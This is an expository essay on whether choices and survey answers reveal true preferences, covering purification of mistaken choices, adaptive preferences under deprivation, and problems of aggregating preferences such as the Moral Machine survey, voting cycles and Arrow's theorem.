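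Economists have proposed general warning signs that a choice may not show what a person really wants. *The Precarious Case of the True Preferences* (Špecián, 2019) finds some of them inadequate. On one list, choices are suspect if they are passive, complex, spread over time, influenced by marketing or made with little experience. Few choices would pass all of these tests, and there's no obvious point at which a person becomes experienced enough for her choice to count. Another list includes the advice to rely on well-informed choices. But wine tastes different to a connoisseur than to an ordinary drinker, so her well-informed choices may be a poor guide to what the ordinary drinker would enjoy.

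The second list also recommends putting people's long-run choices ahead of their impulsive ones, which would probably favour fruit. In an experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, workers chose a free snack to eat a week later. When the day came, the experimenters unexpectedly let them choose again. Of those who had picked something healthy, between 62 and 82 per cent switched to something unhealthy, depending on how hungry they were at each stage. An economist who blames the switch on impulse would discard the later choice. Špecián replies that favouring the long run is itself a value judgment, and that people may profess sensible long-run preferences because they sound good. The workers may have switched because they were too hungry to think clearly, or they may have first picked something healthy because they enjoyed feeling virtuous.

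### A perfect reasoner in the cafeteria

Infante and colleagues think purification has a deeper problem because there may be no consistent preference to recover. They imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but never makes an error. He has Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and a memory that holds every published fact. If Joe has a hidden preference between cake and fruit, SuperReasoner's choices should reveal it.

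SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. If these facts make the fruit better overall, he will take the fruit wherever it is displayed. But suppose there is no correct formula for trading health against enjoyment, so the facts don't settle which is better. He still feels Joe's inclination towards whatever is at the front, and he breaks no principle of reasoning by acting on it, so he may choose just as Joe does. In that case, the manager could remove every error from Joe's choices and they would still depend on where she puts the food.

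A critic could insist that a rational person must have a preference between any two options. Infante and colleagues answer that SuperReasoner would then have to make one up. The manager couldn't discover which preference SuperReasoner had made up, and it would be hard to claim that Joe had held it all along.

The argument assumes, but does not prove, that the facts leave open what Joe prefers. He may care much more about his health than about a few minutes of pleasure and never have thought about it at lunch. But economists who claim to recover his preference need a reason to think he has one, and the fact that he is prone to error is not such a reason.

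Hausman disputed the objection, questioning whether purified preferences lack a basis in psychology and whether there is so little evidence about them. He also distinguished his position from that of the behavioural economists under attack. For him, preferences are only evidence of welfare. A doctor can discard a reading from a thermometer that has been lying in the sun, since the patient still has a temperature. Similarly, an economist who thinks fruit is better for Joe can discard his choice of cake as misleading evidence, whether or not Joe has a hidden preference. Hausman doesn't claim that sound reasoning always produces a preference between two options.

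This is a good defence of discarding some choices when measuring welfare. It helps less if the manager is trying to find out what Joe wants, because she would learn that fruit is better for him but have no grounds for saying he would agree.

Infante and colleagues suggest a more modest way to use inconsistent choices, which they call regularisation. A doctor treating an unconscious patient may have only the patient's inconsistent answers to an old questionnaire about risky treatments. Because she has to act, she may reasonably adjust the answers until they fit a model she can use. An economist who maps unemployment does much the same when he assigns each person with two homes to one of them. Neither adjustment uncovers a hidden fact about the person. The manager could likewise record Joe as a fruit eater for planning purposes, as long as she doesn't tell him that fruit is what he really wants.

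### Valuing opportunities instead

Sugden proposes that economists stop looking for informed preferences and instead judge arrangements by the opportunities they give people, meaning the range of options each person can choose from. He thinks these opportunities have value whether or not the person's choices are consistent. He regards a person as responsible for all of her actions, past, present and future, so if Joe chooses cake on Monday and fruit on Tuesday, both choices are equally his own.

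Both layouts give Joe the same two options, so they are equally good by this criterion, and the manager doesn't need to know what he would want on reflection. Adding soup would be better, because he might want it one day, and removing the cake for his own good would be worse.

Fumagalli (2022), in *Preferences versus opportunities*, concedes that preference-based economics has some problems but denies that opportunities are a more informative basis. By Sugden's definition, one set of options gives a customer more opportunity than another if it contains everything in the other set plus something he might conceivably want. A counter with cake and fruit can't be compared this way with one that offers soup and salad, even if the customer dislikes both. His opportunities also depend on what other people do, because he can have cake only if nobody ahead of him in the queue has taken the last slice.

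The first of these problems applies to the bridge. A resident would gain the opportunity to cross the river but lose the opportunity to spend $400 a year on something else. Neither set of options contains the other, so the council can't use the criterion to decide whether to build.

Sugden could reply that he isn't trying to measure welfare, and that governments shouldn't try to maximise it. Fumagalli considers this too radical, since most economists in the field agree that improving people's welfare is a significant goal of policy. That seems a fair criticism of using opportunity for every comparison. But it doesn't show that the missing preferences exist, and the manager can still use Sugden's criterion to decide against removing the cake.

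### Asking people to reconsider

The manager could show Joe both of his choices and ask him which is the mistake, instead of deciding for herself. The statistician Leonard Savage once asked himself the same question about his answers to two hypothetical choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais. The first was between $500,000 for certain and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Savage preferred the certain $500,000. The second was between an 11 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million, and he preferred the chance of $2.5 million.

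Together these preferences contradicted Savage's own theory of rational choice. He saw why by imagining that each prize depended on the same draw from 100 numbered tickets:

| Ticket drawn | First choice: safer option | First choice: riskier option | Second choice: safer option | Second choice: riskier option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $500,000 | nothing | $500,000 | nothing |
| 2–11 | $500,000 | $2.5 million | $500,000 | $2.5 million |
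| 12–100 | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing | nothing |

Within each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option Savage takes, so only tickets 1 to 11 should affect his decision. The two choices are identical on those tickets. He then asked himself whether he would give up $500,000 for a ten-in-eleven chance of winning $2.5 million. He wouldn't, so he reversed his second preference and said he had corrected an error.

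Savage used his answer to a third question to settle the other two because he felt surer of it. Infante and colleagues find nothing wrong with this but deny that it was the only correct solution. Savage would have been just as consistent if he had kept his second preference and reversed his first.

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested whether other people would also correct themselves. Their 110 participants, mostly undergraduates, made decisions that could affect how much they earned. They first saw six principles of rational choice, presented as simple rules about coloured circles. For each rule, they decided whether to have their choices determined by it or to choose for themselves. Under one rule, if you pick A when A, B and C are on offer, you also pick A when only A and B are. The participants also saw six control rules that prescribed the opposite.

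Participants then made 33 choices among lotteries, many of which the researchers had selected to tempt people into breaking the rules. For example, someone might see a 20 per cent chance of $10, a 40 per cent chance of $6 and a 20 per cent chance of $7. She might take the chance of $10, which is plainly better than the chance of $7, but switch to the chance of $6 when the $7 lottery is no longer there. Finally, participants saw each rule they had accepted next to the choices that broke it. They could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was.

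About 85 per cent of participants accepted each of the six principles, compared with about 10 per cent for the opposite rules. Those who accepted a principle were no more likely to follow it. They broke it 30 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who hadn't accepted it, a difference small enough to be chance. In the 468 cases where participants had broken a principle they accepted, 47 per cent of the time they changed their choices to fit it, 13 per cent of the time they dropped the principle, and 37 per cent of the time they left the inconsistency alone.

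Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the choices that participants later changed as mistakes by the participants' own standards. But some participants may just have been obeying whichever rule they had ticked. The opposite rules help test for this. In the laboratory, people who had accepted an opposite rule changed their choices to fit it in only 20 per cent of cases. However, a shorter online experiment with 500 people tested independence, the principle that Savage had broken, and found that participants changed their choices to fit independence and to fit its opposite equally often, in 31 per cent of cases.

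Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the laboratory data one principle at a time. People were reliably more willing to revise their choices to fit a principle than to fit its opposite in only two cases: the rule about picking A from a smaller set, and transitivity, which says that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A new experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for the first rule, with smaller effects. Bayle and colleagues found no evidence that people regard violations of the other four principles as mistakes. They suggest that some of those principles are too complicated for people to see where their choices went wrong, in which case leaving a choice unchanged doesn't show that the person stands by it.

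This evidence supports purification only in some cases. People sometimes treat their own inconsistency as an error, especially when the principle they violated is easy to grasp. But someone can want to be consistent without having an underlying preference for consistency to reveal. Joe might agree that the position of the food shouldn't matter, but he could follow that rule by always taking cake or by always taking fruit. He might also be happy to let the position of the food determine which he takes, because he likes both.

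### Choices people would want to repeat

Ferreira proposes asking the person more directly whether, at the time of the evaluation, she would want herself to make the same choice again in the same circumstances. If she would, the choice is confirmed. The observer sets aside unconfirmed choices and applies Bernheim and Rangel's rule to the rest.

Suppose the manager asks Joe about both of his lunches. If he confirms only one choice, the food he chose that time ranks above the other. If he confirms both, cake and fruit remain unranked, and if he confirms neither, she has no choices left to rank them by. The method can therefore give the manager an answer that the original rule couldn't, and Joe himself decides which of his choices to discard.

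Ferreira's method also handles changes of mind better than Bernheim and Rangel's original rule. In one of Ferreira's examples, Norah used to order pork chops but now orders a vegetable roast, because she has come to object to animal suffering. The original rule leaves the two dishes unranked because she has chosen both. Ferreira's method ranks the roast higher if she no longer confirms the pork chops. Careful deliberation doesn't guarantee that someone will confirm a choice. Norah might think hard about travel insurance, buy the standard policy and later wish she had bought the better one.

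People often expect to choose something different from what they would want themselves to choose. Ferreira cites a study by Daniel Benjamin and colleagues in which 929 people considered hypothetical dilemmas, such as whether to take a job that allows more sleep or one that pays more. They said which option they thought they would choose, and then which they would want themselves to choose. The two answers differed 28 per cent of the time.

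Ferreira's question is a way of observing second-order desires, so it shares some of their problems. Joe may say he wants himself to choose fruit because that is the respectable answer. Ferreira accepts that deception, framing and strategic motives can distort such reports, and recommends collecting them under conditions that encourage honesty and reflection.

A confirmed choice need not be an informed one. Ferreira wants to know what people actually judge to be good for them, rather than what they would judge to be good with better information. A resident who was wrong about the bridge tax would confirm her yes if nobody had corrected her. To learn her informed preference, the council would have to correct her before asking, and then it would no longer just be observing her preferences.

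### Finding a preference or creating one

Asking people to reconsider may change what they think. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) notes that existing tests of whether people regard their choices as mistakes all involve some "education" or "preaching".

The reflective dialogue system in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) illustrates the difficulty. In the study, 21 people judged whether a character in a simple computer simulation was behaving respectfully as it gathered apples among its neighbours' orchards. Each participant explained her verdicts on a few examples. A language model then guessed which features of the behaviour had influenced her, suggested others she might consider, and asked her why each did or didn't matter. After answering, she could revise her definition of respect. The system later asked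 her about the example for which its prediction of her verdict was least certain.

Using the whole conversation, the system predicted participants' verdicts on new examples with 68 per cent accuracy, adjusted for how common each verdict was. A version without the reflective questions reached 59 per cent. In a second study, in which nine people judged moral dilemmas for a self-driving car, the figures were 65 and 53 per cent. Both samples were small. In the second study, a conventional statistical model reached 79 per cent, but it had learned from 30 of each person's verdicts, while the dialogue system had used only six examples.

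The reflective questions apparently improved the predictions, but this doesn't show that participants already had the standards they expressed. Participants finished the dialogue before giving the verdicts that the system had to predict. If one of the system's suggestions led someone to care about picking up litter, she would have mentioned litter in the conversation and then applied her new standard to the later examples. Blair and colleagues report that the suggestions "actively shaped" how participants defined respect. They don't regard this as a failure, because they think people have to construct their preferences in unfamiliar situations.

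Researchers could better tell whether conversations reveal preferences or create them by randomly assigning people to different conversations. Suppose many people choose as Joe does, and half of them talk to an adviser who begins with health while the other half talk to one who begins with enjoyment. Both advisers give the same accurate information, and the researchers ask everyone again a month later. If nearly everyone settles on fruit whichever adviser they had, the conversations probably brought out a preference they already had. If people's final choices depend on the adviser, the conversations helped to create the preference.

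A preference Joe forms this way is still his, and the manager has good reason to respect it from then on. But it doesn't show that he wanted fruit all along, and she can't assume that customers who have never had the conversation share it.

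## Preferences adapted to poor circumstances

An adaptive preference is one shaped by the lack of better options. Suppose a resident says she doesn't want a bridge, says so again a month later, and knows exactly what it would cost. If she stopped wanting one because three councils in a row refused to build it, we might still doubt that a town with no bridge suits her.

In a fable that goes back to Aesop, a hungry fox can't reach some ripe grapes and declares them sour. In *Sour Grapes*, the social theorist Jon Elster (1983) called this process adaptive preference formation and introduced the term adaptive preferences for the preferences it shapes. His chapter *Sour grapes* uses adaptive preferences to argue against utilitarians who judge an arrangement by how well it satisfies people's wants. On that view, the fox loses nothing if somebody else takes the grapes, since he thinks they are sour.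 But he thinks so only because he was convinced he would never get them, so his opinion is a poor reason for giving them to somebody else.

In a preface to Elster's book, the philosopher Richard Holton adds that the fable is slightly misleading. The grapes aren't sour, so the fox is making a mistake that better information would correct. A fox who had stopped wanting grapes, without any false belief about them, would be a harder case, because full information wouldn't change his preference. If preferences could adapt without limit, every arrangement would end up satisfying them, so the aim of satisfying preferences wouldn't help us choose among arrangements.

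### Other ways to stop wanting something

People may stop asking for what they can't have without deciding, like the fox in the fable, that the grapes were sour. Suppose a young woman wants to be a doctor, but the only medical school within reach doesn't admit women. Ten years later she is a botanist and says she is content with her work. At least four different histories could explain that answer.

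A woman whom medical school would never admit may come to think, without noticing why, that doctors lead miserable lives. Elster calls this adaptation. Or she may know that the school won't take her and set out to love botany. Elster calls this character planning and doesn't object to it. Stoics and Buddhists recommend something similar. According to *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn, 2011), Elster thought that adaptation usually works by devaluing what is out of reach and tends to go further than it needs to, while planning works by placing more value on what is within reach.

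In the third history, she spent a summer in a hospital and found that she couldn't stand the sight of blood. What she learned about medicine would still put her off if the school changed its rules, whereas the unaware adapter might well change her mind back.

In the fourth, she is resigned. She has stopped applying to study medicine and no longer mentions it, but she still ranks it first, so her preference hasn't changed. *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* argues that critics of preference-based welfare overlook this possibility when they write about poor women in the global South. A woman may still prefer better conditions even if she feels no active desire for them. If so, a theory that equates welfare with satisfied preferences already implies that she is badly off. Researchers who asked the botanist only whether she was content would miss this preference, but they might find it by asking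 whether she would rather have been a doctor.

### Contentment among the deprived

The best-known evidence is a health survey from India in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, which the economist Amartya Sen used. Begon's *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015) reports that 48.5 per cent of widowers described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 2.5 per cent of widows, although the widows suffered more from malnutrition and related illness. If a government had allocated doctors according to these complaints, it would have sent nearly all of them to the men. Sen attributed the difference in complaints to women having learned to expect less food and poorer health.

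These figures record how people rated their health, not what they wanted. A widow who called her health good may have been comparing herself with other widows, and might gladly have accepted more food if offered it. The survey shows that deprived people can describe their condition without complaint, but not that they had stopped wanting what they lacked.

In *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh who were badly undernourished and had no reliable clean water. They apparently felt no anger about this until a government programme encouraged them to discuss their situation, and then they began to demand better services. Nussbaum also describes Vasanti, who stayed for years with a violent husband. Vasanti thought the abuse was painful and bad, but also part of a woman's lot, so she seems to have been resigned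 rather than content.

### From adapted preferences to a doubtful consensus

Cases like these support a general argument about what agreement can show:

1. People who can't get something often come to want it less, or to judge their lives by a lower standard.
2. In an unjust society, many people can't get things that they are owed.
3. So many of them will say they are content, whether or not they would have chosen their situation from a better starting point.
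4. An answer that people would give in either case is weak evidence about which case they are in.
5. So a satisfied consensus in an unjust society, even a unanimous one, is weak evidence that people have what they want.

Invented numbers can illustrate the fourth step. Suppose a woman is equally likely to be deprived or not, and 90 per cent of women who aren't deprived say they are content. If only 30 per cent of deprived women say so, a contented answer raises the chance that a woman isn't deprived from 50 to 75 per cent. If adaptation leads 75 per cent of deprived women to say so, the same answer raises the chance only to about 55 per cent. Interviewing more women won't help much, because the same conditions have shaped all their answers.

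Complaints remain informative even when people adapt to deprivation. In that case, 25 per cent of deprived people still say they are discontented, compared with 10 per cent of others, so a complaint raises the chance that the woman is deprived to 71 per cent. When nearly everyone is satisfied and a few people from the poorest district are not, those few deserve more attention than they would get in a simple count.

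One objection to the conclusion is that if the fox really has stopped wanting grapes, he does have what he wants. To keep the conclusion, we have to either read "what they want" as what people would have wanted if they had had better options, or replace it with what is good for them or what they are owed.

Begon thinks that writers on justice often confuse preferences that are a poor guide to a person's own interests with preferences that are a poor guide to what she is entitled to. A kidnap victim's attachment to her captor is a poor guide to both, since she would be better off free and is entitled to freedom. The fox would be better off with the grapes but has no right to them. A widow who eats less so that her children can eat may be judging her own interests correctly, especially if she will depend on those children later, but her preference is no reason to give widowers priority for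 health care.

This distinction helps address the worry that it is insulting to say people have adapted their preferences to their circumstances. We can deny that the widows' contentment determines what they are owed without calling them irrational.

### Choosing which adaptations to distrust

Almost every preference is adapted to something. People want jobs they have heard of and music they grew up with. Nussbaum points out, in a passage Begon quotes, that it is often good when adults give up a childhood dream of being the world's best opera singer or basketball player. If adaptation alone discredited a preference, hardly any survey answer would count, and anyone could dismiss any result they disliked. Anyone who rejects a preference as adapted therefore needs a way to tell which adaptations discredit a preference and which don't.

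Elster distinguishes adaptive preferences from character planning by how the preference arose. The fox's preference changed behind his back, as Elster puts it, whereas the character planner changed hers deliberately. But Colburn notes that people form most of their preferences unconsciously, including the wish to eat when hungry and to sleep when tired, and there is nothing wrong with those. Elster also says that a person's drives shape adaptive preferences, whereas preferences about what to prefer guide character planners. But in a case from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, a wife raised to be obedient doesn't want to wash the dishes, and wishes she didn't have such disobedient wants. Her preference about what to prefer is the one that looks like a product of her circumstances.

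Colburn repairs this account by asking whether an influence can explain a preference only while the person is unaware of it. He calls such influences covert. The fox can't go on rejecting the grapes for their sourness once he sees that he calls them sour because they are out of reach. If a cinema hides single-frame advertisements for ice cream in a film, people leave their seats wanting ice cream and thinking of its taste. Once they learn about the advertisements, they either find that they have other reasons for wanting ice cream or come to see the desire as an unwanted craving. Hunger isn't covert, because people go on wanting food when they know why they want it.

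This seems the best version of Elster's idea, and an interviewer could try applying it by telling people what may have shaped their answers. The replies would need careful interpretation, since people readily give reasons after the fact, as Wu's participants did for choices they had never made. This version also doesn't rule out preferences that people have knowingly adapted. A servant who knows he will never be free, and trains himself to enjoy serving, has no hidden influence to discover, and a whole class of such servants could honestly report that they were satisfied.

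For Nussbaum, a change in preferences is a problem only if it leads people to prefer something they should not. She discusses educational videos that an Indian organisation of self-employed women made to show women their options. Nobody would call it progress, she says, if the videos had taught women never to leave home, or to accept beatings as their natural lot. We approve of the videos because we already think that self-respect and earning a living are good.

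Nussbaum's standard is a list of central capabilities, which are real opportunities to do and be things that a flourishing life requires, such as being healthy and well nourished. Social decisions should take account of preferences for these capabilities, but not of habitual preferences against having them. Nussbaum also hopes that people from many cultures would agree on the list. Begon worries that this is circular, because the people who settle the list must have reliable preferences, and their preferences count as reliable only if they already value what is on it. Agreement reached that way can't be much evidence for the list.

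Judging preferences by their content alone also seems to condemn too many of them. A man who becomes a monk after a comfortable life may want the same bare room as a woman who has never been allowed anything else, yet only her preference looks suspicious. Begon therefore proposes that people needn't value an opportunity, but must have had it before their rejection of it counts against its importance. At least for deciding what everybody is owed, this gives weight to the monk's opinion of possessions but not to the deprived woman's.

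For Begon, what people are owed depends on what they can reasonably expect in their time. A person in the sixteenth century who was as unhealthy and as content as Sen's widows might therefore have had a reliable preference, even though the widows did not. That sounds odd as a claim about how well their lives went, but it makes more sense as a rule about whose opinion should guide twentieth-century health policy.

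The philosopher Serene Khader tests a preference by asking whether people would keep it under better conditions. According to a review of her book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, she defines adaptive preferences as ones that are inconsistent with basic flourishing, that formed under conditions that don't support it, and that "we believe people might be persuaded to transform" after examining them and experiencing better conditions. They needn't be irrational or unconscious. The preferences of the women in Andhra Pradesh seem to fit, since the women changed their minds once somebody raised the subject.

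Khader is equally interested in outsiders' mistakes. They may take a choice for a preference when the person is only choosing the best of bad options. They may overlook a trade-off that someone else has imposed. A woman who has unprotected sex with a husband who may have HIV isn't indifferent to her health if she could lose her income and physical safety by refusing. Outsiders may also mistake an unfamiliar way of living well for deprivation. Khader proposes that anyone who wants to intervene start with a vague idea of flourishing and work out the details with the people concerned.

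Of the three tests, Khader's comes closest to asking people themselves, which is an advantage if the aim is to find out what they want. It also requires the longest wait, because nobody can apply it fully until conditions improve. Until then it relies on a prediction by outsiders, and if they persuade somebody to change her mind, they may have given her a new preference instead of uncovering an old one. Khader also allows that some adaptive preferences are rational, and says that in those cases only the conditions should change. The reviewer objects that it then isn't clear why anyone should call the preference adaptive, since there is nothing wrong with it.

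### Disabled people's testimony

Many disabled people say they value their lives as they are, and some say they value being disabled. Other people often attribute this to adaptation, which the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes thinks is usually a mistake. In her book *The Minority Body*, she relies heavily on what disabled people report and argues that a physical disability may be good, bad or indifferent for a person, "depending on what it is combined with".

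Barnes focuses on the idea, drawn from Sen and Nussbaum, that people form adaptive preferences because their options are restricted, and that what they prefer is worse than the alternative. A critic who dismisses a deaf woman's testimony on this basis has to assume that being deaf is worse than hearing, but her testimony was meant to help settle whether it is.

In earlier work, including *Disability and adaptive preference* (2009), Barnes also compared being disabled with being gay or female. Being gay or female can make life harder in a prejudiced society, but we don't usually conclude that gay people who are glad to be gay have fooled themselves. She contrasted such facts about who a person is with wrongs that other people inflict, such as violence in a marriage, which give us a reason to distrust the victim's acceptance of them.

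Begon agrees with most of this but divides the cases differently. Deaf people often lack education or work because hearing people designed the schools and workplaces, which is a wrong inflicted from outside, even if deafness itself is not. Begon also rejects the claim that deaf or blind people can't use their senses in the way Nussbaum's list requires. Helen Keller, who was both, told sighted readers that they "do not realise how many things are tangible". So deaf and blind people's preference for their own lives can count in full. Chronic pain is different, because it takes away central capabilities however society is arranged. If somebody in constant pain said that freedom from pain was unimportant, Begon would not let this decide what others are owed, though the person might be perfectly rational.

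Patients often rate their condition more favourably than the public does. In 1978 David Sackett and George Torrance asked both groups to value life on kidney dialysis, on a scale where 0 is death and 1 is full health. The public's average was 0.39 and the patients' was 0.56. In 2005 Jason Riis and colleagues had 49 dialysis patients and 49 healthy people record their moods at intervals over a week. The patients' moods were about as good as the healthy group's, although healthy people expected dialysis to make them much less happy.

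Two explanations fit the difference in ratings. The public may picture the shock of falling ill and forget that people get used to treatment, or patients may have lowered their standard for a good life. The mood records support the first explanation, because a patient noting how she feels at a given moment isn't judging her whole life. But the records don't settle the question, since patients might also use the mood scale differently from other people.

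Unlike the fox, the patients could feel fairly cheerful and still strongly prefer to be well. Their rating of 0.56 came from asking them how many years in good health would be as good as a longer life on dialysis, and it means that they valued ten years on dialysis less than six in good health. It would be wrong to infer from their moods that they didn't want new kidneys, or from their wish for kidneys that they must be miserable.

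### Approval after the change

People's later approval of a change imposed on them does little to justify it if the change would have produced that approval whatever its merits. A woman brainwashed by a cult will say she is glad she joined, but she would say the same of almost any cult that had brainwashed her.

The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve, in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, agrees that coercion, oppression or unduly limiting circumstances can discredit a person's later view. He then shows that a difficulty remains even without them. In his example, Paul is a struggling artist who could become a successful banker and would come to love the work. Paul cares about both his success and what sort of person he is. Staying an artist scores 0.8 out of 1 by his present values, and becoming a contented banker scores 0.3. The banker's life scores 1 by the values he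 would have afterwards.

If we judge each life by the values Paul would have while living it, becoming a banker makes him better off, moving him from 0.8 to 1, but we ignore his present wish not to become that kind of person. If we judge both lives by his present values, he falls from 0.8 to 0.3, but once he is a banker we would be judging him by values he no longer holds. Averaging his values over time doesn't help much either. After thirty years as an artist and ten as a banker, the average might imply that Paul would benefit from evening classes in art appreciation, although he now sees no point in them.

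Voorhoeve concludes that no measure based on satisfied preferences can fully respect a person's own view of her good when that view changes. He suggests instead using a list of things that people with different values can recognise as important, including the conditions that let them keep or develop the values they want to have. His proposal is close to Nussbaum's approach, but the problem that leads him to it also arises for people who are perfectly free.

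Later approval would be better evidence if people who had lived both ways agreed regardless of which way they had moved, but sometimes they don't. In 2006 Dylan Smith and colleagues found that former colostomy patients, whose bowels had emptied into a bag through an opening in the abdomen, placed a lower value on life with a colostomy than current patients did. Either the current patients had adapted in a way that made them overrate their situation, or the former patients had forgotten how well they coped.

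If a council built a bridge despite residents' objections, nine in ten residents might approve of it ten years later. Some would have learned that it saved them time, but others might have got used to it, just as they would have got used to not having one. The council could learn more by also surveying a similar town that had rejected a bridge. If nine in ten people there were just as glad to be without one, the approval in both towns would be little evidence of which had chosen better.

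## Combining many people's answers, and agreement for conflicting reasons

Even if the council knew what each resident would want with good information and decent alternatives, it would have only 100 separate preferences. Before it can say that the town wants a bridge, it has to decide whose preferences to count and how to combine them. This is hard when people disagree. Agreement can also mislead, because people can want the same thing for reasons that contradict each other.

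### Who counts and who answers

Suppose 60 more people live across the river, where the approach road would run, and only ten of them want the bridge. If the council includes them, support falls from 90 per cent to 100 out of 160, or about 63 per cent. A vote can't settle whether to include them, since the council would first have to decide who could take part in that vote. It could count everyone the decision binds, which here means everyone who would pay the tax, or everyone it affects, including the people beside the road and perhaps children who will use the bridge long after most of today's taxpayers have died. Choosing between these is a moral question that better sampling can't answer.

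If the council sent out 400 questionnaires about bridges and got 100 back, 90 of them saying yes, support among the 400 could be anywhere from 22.5 to 97.5 per cent, depending on what the other 300 think. Neither extreme is likely, but the people who replied probably care more about bridges than those who didn't. Sending out ten times as many questionnaires wouldn't narrow the range if still only a quarter of people replied.

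### Forty million answers to a restricted question

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, asked visitors to a website to decide whom a self-driving car should kill when it couldn't stop in time. Visitors from 233 countries and territories made about 40 million decisions, in ten languages. They had chosen to visit, so they weren't a representative sample of any country. The site's limits on what they could say were a bigger problem.

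Visitors to the Moral Machine website chose whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. Their answers suggested that people wanted cars to spare women over men, the young over the old and the rich over the poor. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that the format created this apparent preference for inequality, because every dilemma made visitors favour somebody. When Bigman and Gray let people say that the car should treat both lives equally, most people chose that.

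The same people could produce both results. Suppose 80 per cent of people want cars to ignore age, and the other 20 per cent want them to save the young. If a website makes everyone choose between young and old, and the 80 per cent split evenly, then 60 per cent of the answers will favour the young. With 40 million answers, that figure would be very precise, but it would still be wrong to report it as what most people want.

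The wording of the third option also mattered. Critics pointed out that Bigman and Gray's first study had described equal treatment in favourable terms. The second study used less favourable terms, and the share choosing equal treatment was 16 to 27 percentage points lower on half of the questions. "Equal" is also ambiguous, because a car could treat people equally by choosing at random, by always staying in its lane, or by saving the larger group whoever was in it.

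### Averages that suit few people

An average can hide groups who want different things. Awad and colleagues found three major clusters of countries with different patterns of answers, so a car that followed the worldwide pattern might suit none of them very well.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed what 1,500 people wrote in an existing survey, PRISM, about how an AI system should behave, and found opposing camps. Of the 229 who mentioned whether it should seem human, 57 per cent wanted it to, 33 per cent were against it and the rest had mixed feelings. One person complained of "cold and robotic responses", while another found human-like AI "very creepy". Of the 162 who mentioned guardrails, meaning limits on what the system will say or do, 65 per cent wanted them and 23 per cent rejected them, often as censorship.

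Developers often train a chatbot on a single score that combines many people's ratings. If half the users want its warmth set at 2 out of 10 and the other half want 8, the average of 5 suits neither group. A setting that users can change would work better, and some respondents suggested this by adding phrases like "unless otherwise asked".

The evidence that these camps exist is stronger than the evidence for their size. The respondents were English-speaking online workers who wrote about 40 words each, and someone who didn't mention guardrails may still have cared about them. When a second person independently classified a tenth of the answers, the two classifiers agreed only moderately about which values the answers expressed (0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

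### Majorities that go in circles

A council could avoid averages by comparing options two at a time and letting the majority decide. But suppose three councillors rank the options like this:

| Councillor | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ruth | Bridge | Ferry | No crossing |
| Omar | Ferry | No crossing | Bridge |
| Ines | No crossing | Bridge | Ferry |

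Ruth, Omar and Ines each have consistent preferences. Ruth wants to get across, the faster the better. Omar would like a cheap ferry but thinks a bridge would ruin the town. Ines would rather the town spent nothing, but if it has to spend money, she wants something that will last.

Ruth and Ines prefer the bridge to the ferry. Ruth and Omar prefer the ferry to no crossing. Omar and Ines prefer no crossing to the bridge. Whatever the council picks, two of the three would rather have something else. If the three of them vote on two options and then put the winner against the third option, the third option always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes chooses the result.

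Larger majorities can also form a cycle if there are more options. Suppose 100 residents all want a bridge but disagree about which of ten sites to use. Ten of them rank the sites in order from 1 to 10. Another ten start with site 2 and put site 1 last, another ten start with site 3 and put sites 1 and 2 last, in that order, and so on for each starting site. Then 90 residents prefer site 1 to site 2, 90 prefer site 2 to site 3, and so on, and 90 prefer site 10 to site 1.

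Cycles needn't be common. If each of three people is equally likely to hold any of the six possible rankings of three options, a cycle occurs in 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or about 6 per cent. Cycles can't occur among an odd number of voters if the options lie along a line, such as bridges with two, four or six lanes, and each voter likes an option less the further it is from her favourite in either direction.

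Arrow's theorem shows that the difficulty is not peculiar to majority voting. Kenneth Arrow looked for a rule that turns individual rankings into a group ranking and meets four conditions:

- It always produces a complete and consistent group ranking, whatever rankings people hold.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranks it higher.
- The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.
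- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preference between any two options always prevails.

He proved that no rule meets all four when there are at least three options and a finite group of at least two people.

Most real rules violate one of these conditions. Suppose five residents each give two points to their first choice and one to their second. Three rank the bridge first, the ferry second and no crossing last. Two rank the ferry first, no crossing second and the bridge last. The ferry wins by 7 points to 6. If those two residents come to prefer the bridge to no crossing, the bridge wins by 8 to 7, although nobody has changed how they rank the bridge against the ferry. This violates the third condition, but a town could reasonably accept it.

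The theorem shows only that no rule can meet all four conditions for every set of rankings people might hold. It doesn't follow that voting is arbitrary or that groups never have a clear preference. The theorem covers only rules that use rankings, so it doesn't exclude a rule that uses the strength of people's preferences, if there is a way to compare that strength between people. It also doesn't apply when there are only two options, and majority rule then works well except when there is a tie.

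Arrow's theorem applies only when there are three or more options, so it doesn't undermine the 90 per cent result of the council's survey, which offered two. But the council chose those two options and left out the ferry.

### The Pareto principle

Unanimous preferences can't form a cycle if each person's preferences are consistent, which is one reason unanimity seems safe to rely on. Under the Pareto principle, society should rank one option above another if everyone prefers it. This principle is one of Arrow's four conditions, and few economists have questioned it.

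Mongin did question the Pareto principle in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015), which he wrote in 1997. The principle concerns only what people prefer, but he thinks it gets its appeal from two other principles. One is that governments should carry out what citizens unanimously decide. But people might unanimously elect a candidate for tactical reasons even though some of them like her least. The other is that society should choose whatever makes everyone better off. But as the smoker shows, people don't always prefer what is better for them.

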